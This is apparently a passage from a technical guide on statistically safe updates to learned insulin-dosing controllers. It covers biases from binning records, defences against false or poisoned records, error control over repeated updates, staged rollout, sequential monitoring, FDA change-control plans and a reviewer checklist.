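Binning records into time intervals can also reverse cause and effect. Researchers often match each action with observations from the previous interval, so that the learner doesn't use information from after the action. But if a glucose reading and the dose change it prompted fall in the same interval, the reading appears to result from the dose change. Frost and colleagues looked for such pairs in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. When glucose was high, the median delay before an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour interval about 77% of the time. Over 70% of the pairs were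 reversed, and wider intervals reversed more of them.

The researchers ran a trial with 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes to measure the effect on treatment. A competent but imperfect controller generated the training data, with 10 minutes to two hours between decisions. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions resampled to intervals of 10 minutes, two hours and four hours. They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and dataset, and tested the resulting controllers on patients not used in training.

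Controllers trained on data binned into four-hour intervals did worse than the controller that had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original data. Evaluation on the binned data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the controllers achieved, while evaluation on the original data was fairly accurate.

The size of the effect may differ in practice, because the simulator set the time between decisions at random, while clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The evaluation also used fitted Q-evaluation instead of importance weights. But the danger also applies to a safety test, because no confidence bound can correct a harm score computed from distorted records.

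A user can avoid it by computing the harm from the raw readings and keeping the actual time of each decision. Drawing CR and CF once a day also helps, because the draw comes before everything that happens that day. To check quickly for the problem, a user can calculate the baseline's harm from both the raw and the processed records. If the two figures differ, the processing has changed the harm measure.

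### False records

Even one wrong record can change the result. In the earlier example with 2 harmful days in 45, the t-test's upper bound was 9.7%, and the candidate passed a 10% limit. If a sensor failure had hidden a third harmful day, the correct bound would have been 13.0%, and the candidate should have failed.

Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), studied the worst case, in which the false records do the most damage possible. Their diabetes simulation had 1,500 genuine records and a candidate whose true average reward was about a third lower than the baseline's. With ordinary importance weights, 49 false records, or about 3% of the total, were enough to make the candidate pass almost every time, and with self-normalised weights one was enough. Accidental errors would usually do less harm, but the result shows that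 a valid confidence bound gives almost no protection against bad data.

A false record has the most influence when its weight is large, so their remedy, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The user states the largest number of false records to allow for, k, and the largest increase in the bound that they may cause, τ. For ordinary weights and Hoeffding's inequality, the cap is

c = τ / ( √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k))) + k / (n + k) )

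where n is the number of genuine records. With n = 1,500, k = 49, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the cap is about 3.1. In the diabetes simulation with self-normalised weights, a τ of 0.01 raised the number of false records needed from 1 to 65.

Capping the weights makes good candidates less likely to pass, and it protects against false records only if k is at least as large as their true number. Nobody knows that number, though past audits of the sensor or the software can help estimate it. As with any truncated weights, the score has to count harmless days instead of harm.

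For a yes/no harm with equal weights, a simpler precaution is to count k harmless days as harmful, where k is the number of harmful days that may be missing from the records. With 184 relevant days and a 10% limit, Clopper-Pearson allows up to 11 harmful days. A user who suspects that three lows are missing should therefore allow only 8 in the records. A candidate with a true harm rate of 5% would then pass about 43% of the time instead of 79%, so improving the records may be a better option than adding caution. Since the false records may look normal, the user should compare the log with the pump's own dose history and inspect the days with the largest weights by hand.

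### Repeating the update

If a patient's controller goes through twenty updates, each at δ = 0.05, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change can be as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the tests are not independent, the bound on the total risk is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total risk within 0.05, the user can give each of the twenty tests a δ of 0.0025. Each test then needs about 2.15 times as many days for the same chance of passing. In the earlier example with a reduction from 10% to 5%, each test would need about 980 logged days instead of 455, so twenty updates would take more than fifty years. One patient's data can therefore support a few large updates, but not frequent small ones.

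If the number of updates is unknown, the user can halve δ each time, to 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. The total never exceeds 0.05, but the tenth test has a δ of only about 0.00005. The user can instead set a fixed allowance per year. An allowance of 0.05 is practical, but over ten years the chance of at least one harmful update can reach about 40%, even if the years are independent.

Strictly, each test should use new data. Chandak and colleagues reused old test data in later tests because this gave narrower bounds. They acknowledge that the tests are then not fully independent, but found in their simulations that the resulting error could be negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift. This may not hold for other problems.

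Drug researchers use the term *bio-creep* for a gradual decline through a series of treatments, each only slightly worse than the one before. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software that makes medical predictions. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing changes, some of them harmful. Simple approval rules with a fixed error rate per test regularly led to bio-creep.

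Feng and colleagues designed two rules that control errors over the whole series. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits ratios of bad approvals and bad benchmarks. Both use *alpha-investing*, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and a successful test restores some of it. In the simulations, the rules controlled bio-creep without rejecting many more good changes. The chance of any bad approval is never higher than the expected number, so limiting the expected number also limits that chance. A limit on ratios can be less strict, because it may allow more bad approvals as the total number of approvals grows. A patient at risk of severe harm may therefore prefer to limit the expected number or to divide δ.

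*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such rules control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A long series of updates makes that assumption harder to defend.

### Comparing with the original or the latest controller

Suppose the original controller caused hypoglycaemia on 10% of days and the first update reduced this to 5%. If every later candidate only has to match the original, one with a rate of 9% can pass, although that is nearly double the current rate. If each candidate can instead be up to 0.3 percentage points worse than the latest controller, twenty updates can add 6 percentage points. Even without a margin, the test will occasionally pass a worse controller, which then becomes the standard for the next test.

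It is safer to require the candidate's harm to stay both within a fixed total margin of the original controller's and within a small margin of the latest controller's. As with limits on several harms, each test can use the full δ for that update, but a good candidate has to pass both.

The comparison with the original controller also needs recent data. If the original's records are three years old, the user can't tell whether harm fell because the controller improved or because the patient changed. To keep the data current, the software can use the original settings on, say, one day in ten, provided a doctor still considers them acceptable.

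### Releasing a controller in stages

Choosing the controller at random each day makes a gradual release simple. The software might use the new controller on 10% of days in the first month, 50% in the second and 90% after that. If the new controller causes hypoglycaemia on 20% of days and the baseline on 10%, the first month adds an average of 0.3 harmful days, compared with 3 if the new controller were used every day.

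For one patient, the first stage mainly limits exposure to the new controller, because three days of use are enough to reveal only a dramatic failure. A clinic with 100 patients would collect about 300 such days in the same month and could detect a smaller problem. In both cases, the days on the old controller provide a current comparison and data for the next update.

### Checking continuously without false alarms

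Ordinary tests do not allow repeated checks. A two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. The betting method behind some confidence bounds avoids this problem. The monitor starts with a total of 1, and each day under the new controller multiplies it by

1 + λ · (h − L)

where h is 1 for a harmful day and 0 otherwise, L is the harm limit and λ is the stake. With L = 10% and λ = 1.11, a harmful day doubles the total and a harmless day multiplies it by 0.89. If the chance of harm is at or below 10% on every day, whatever happened before, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The user can look every day and stop at any time.

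At a true rate of 20%, the total takes about 70 days to reach 20, and at 40% it takes about 15. A true rate of 12% may never raise an alarm at this stake, and a smaller stake would detect such a small excess better.

The 5% here is the chance of a false alarm. A false alarm only returns the patient to the baseline, so many users should accept a higher chance of one. Setting the alarm threshold at 5 instead of 20 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. When the true rate of the harm is 20%, it also shortens the wait for an alarm from about 70 days to about 36.

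After a long safe period, the total is so small that a later increase in harm takes months to show. The usual solution, called CUSUM, resets the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, so the user sets the average time between them. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, that average is at least 1,000 days. Detection takes about five months at a true rate of 20% and about one month at 40%.

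### When to return to the baseline

The user should write the rule for returning to the baseline before releasing the new controller. The rule should specify the alarm level, the person or program that acts on the alarm, and the time allowed to respond. Some events should trigger a return without any calculation, such as a severe low that requires another person's help, a pregnancy or a new type of sensor. The rule should also include a trigger for missing readings, because the monitor can't raise an alarm without data.

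The baseline may have become unsafe. Settings that suited a child two years ago could be dangerous now, so a doctor should review them at regular intervals. After a return to the baseline, the same candidate needs another test on new episodes before the patient uses it again.

### What regulators ask

The FDA traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and reviewed each later update separately. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe changes in advance, along with a procedure for checking them. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not include specific designs for that procedure.

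FDA's current recommendations are in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Vecchione, describing an earlier release in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer does not need a new marketing application for each change covered by such a plan. The guidance also covers which changes still need a new application and the manufacturer's labelling and quality control responsibilities. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

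A Seldonian algorithm could fit this structure well. The intended changes in the plan could be new ranges of CR and CF within limits set by a doctor. The validation method would include the harm measure, δ, the bound, the data requirements and the rule for repeated tests. The impact assessment would consider what happens if a harmful controller passes. Adding control of background insulin would change what the device does and probably need a new submission.

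US rules also set requirements for the dosing device itself. Federal regulation 21 CFR 862.1356 defines software that calculates doses and commands a connected pump as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", a Class II (moderate-risk) device. A calculator that only recommends a dose falls outside this definition, although other device rules may apply. The special requirements for these controllers include clinical data that represent the intended users. Passing a statistical test on old records would not replace those data. Ozisik and Thomas likewise state that Seldonian guarantees do not replace medical oversight.

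### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Harm measure.** Ask a clinician to rank a sample of recorded days from best to worst, and compare the ranking with the harm scores.
2. **Dates.** Confirm that the user fixed the harm limit, margin, δ, type of bound and rules for excluding days before the search began.
3. **Action probabilities.** Check that the software stored each probability when it made the draw, and that the average weight is close to 1.
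4. **Relevant data.** Count the days and the harmful days within the candidate's range. Do not accept a t-test or bootstrap bound from a sample with no harmful days.
5. **Raw readings.** Recompute the harm from the original sensor data, with the original times.
6. **Changes over time.** Compare the two halves of the record, and list every illness, change of season and change of equipment.
7. **Patients.** Identify whose records the test used. Reject any claim about an individual that rests only on a group average.
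8. **False records.** Ask how many harmful days could be missing, and repeat the test with that many harmless days counted as harmful.
9. **Earlier attempts.** Ask for a list of all previous tests, including failures, and add up their δ values.
10. **Reference controller.** Check the candidate against both the original and the latest controller, with a limit on the total margin.
11. **Monitoring.** Calculate how long the monitor would take to detect a doubling of the harm. If the delay is unacceptable, require a slower release or a lower alarm level.
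12. **Return to the baseline.** Confirm that a doctor has recently reviewed the baseline and that someone has tested the switch back.
13. **Regulatory scope.** Confirm that the approved change control plan covers this update, and that a new submission is not necessary.
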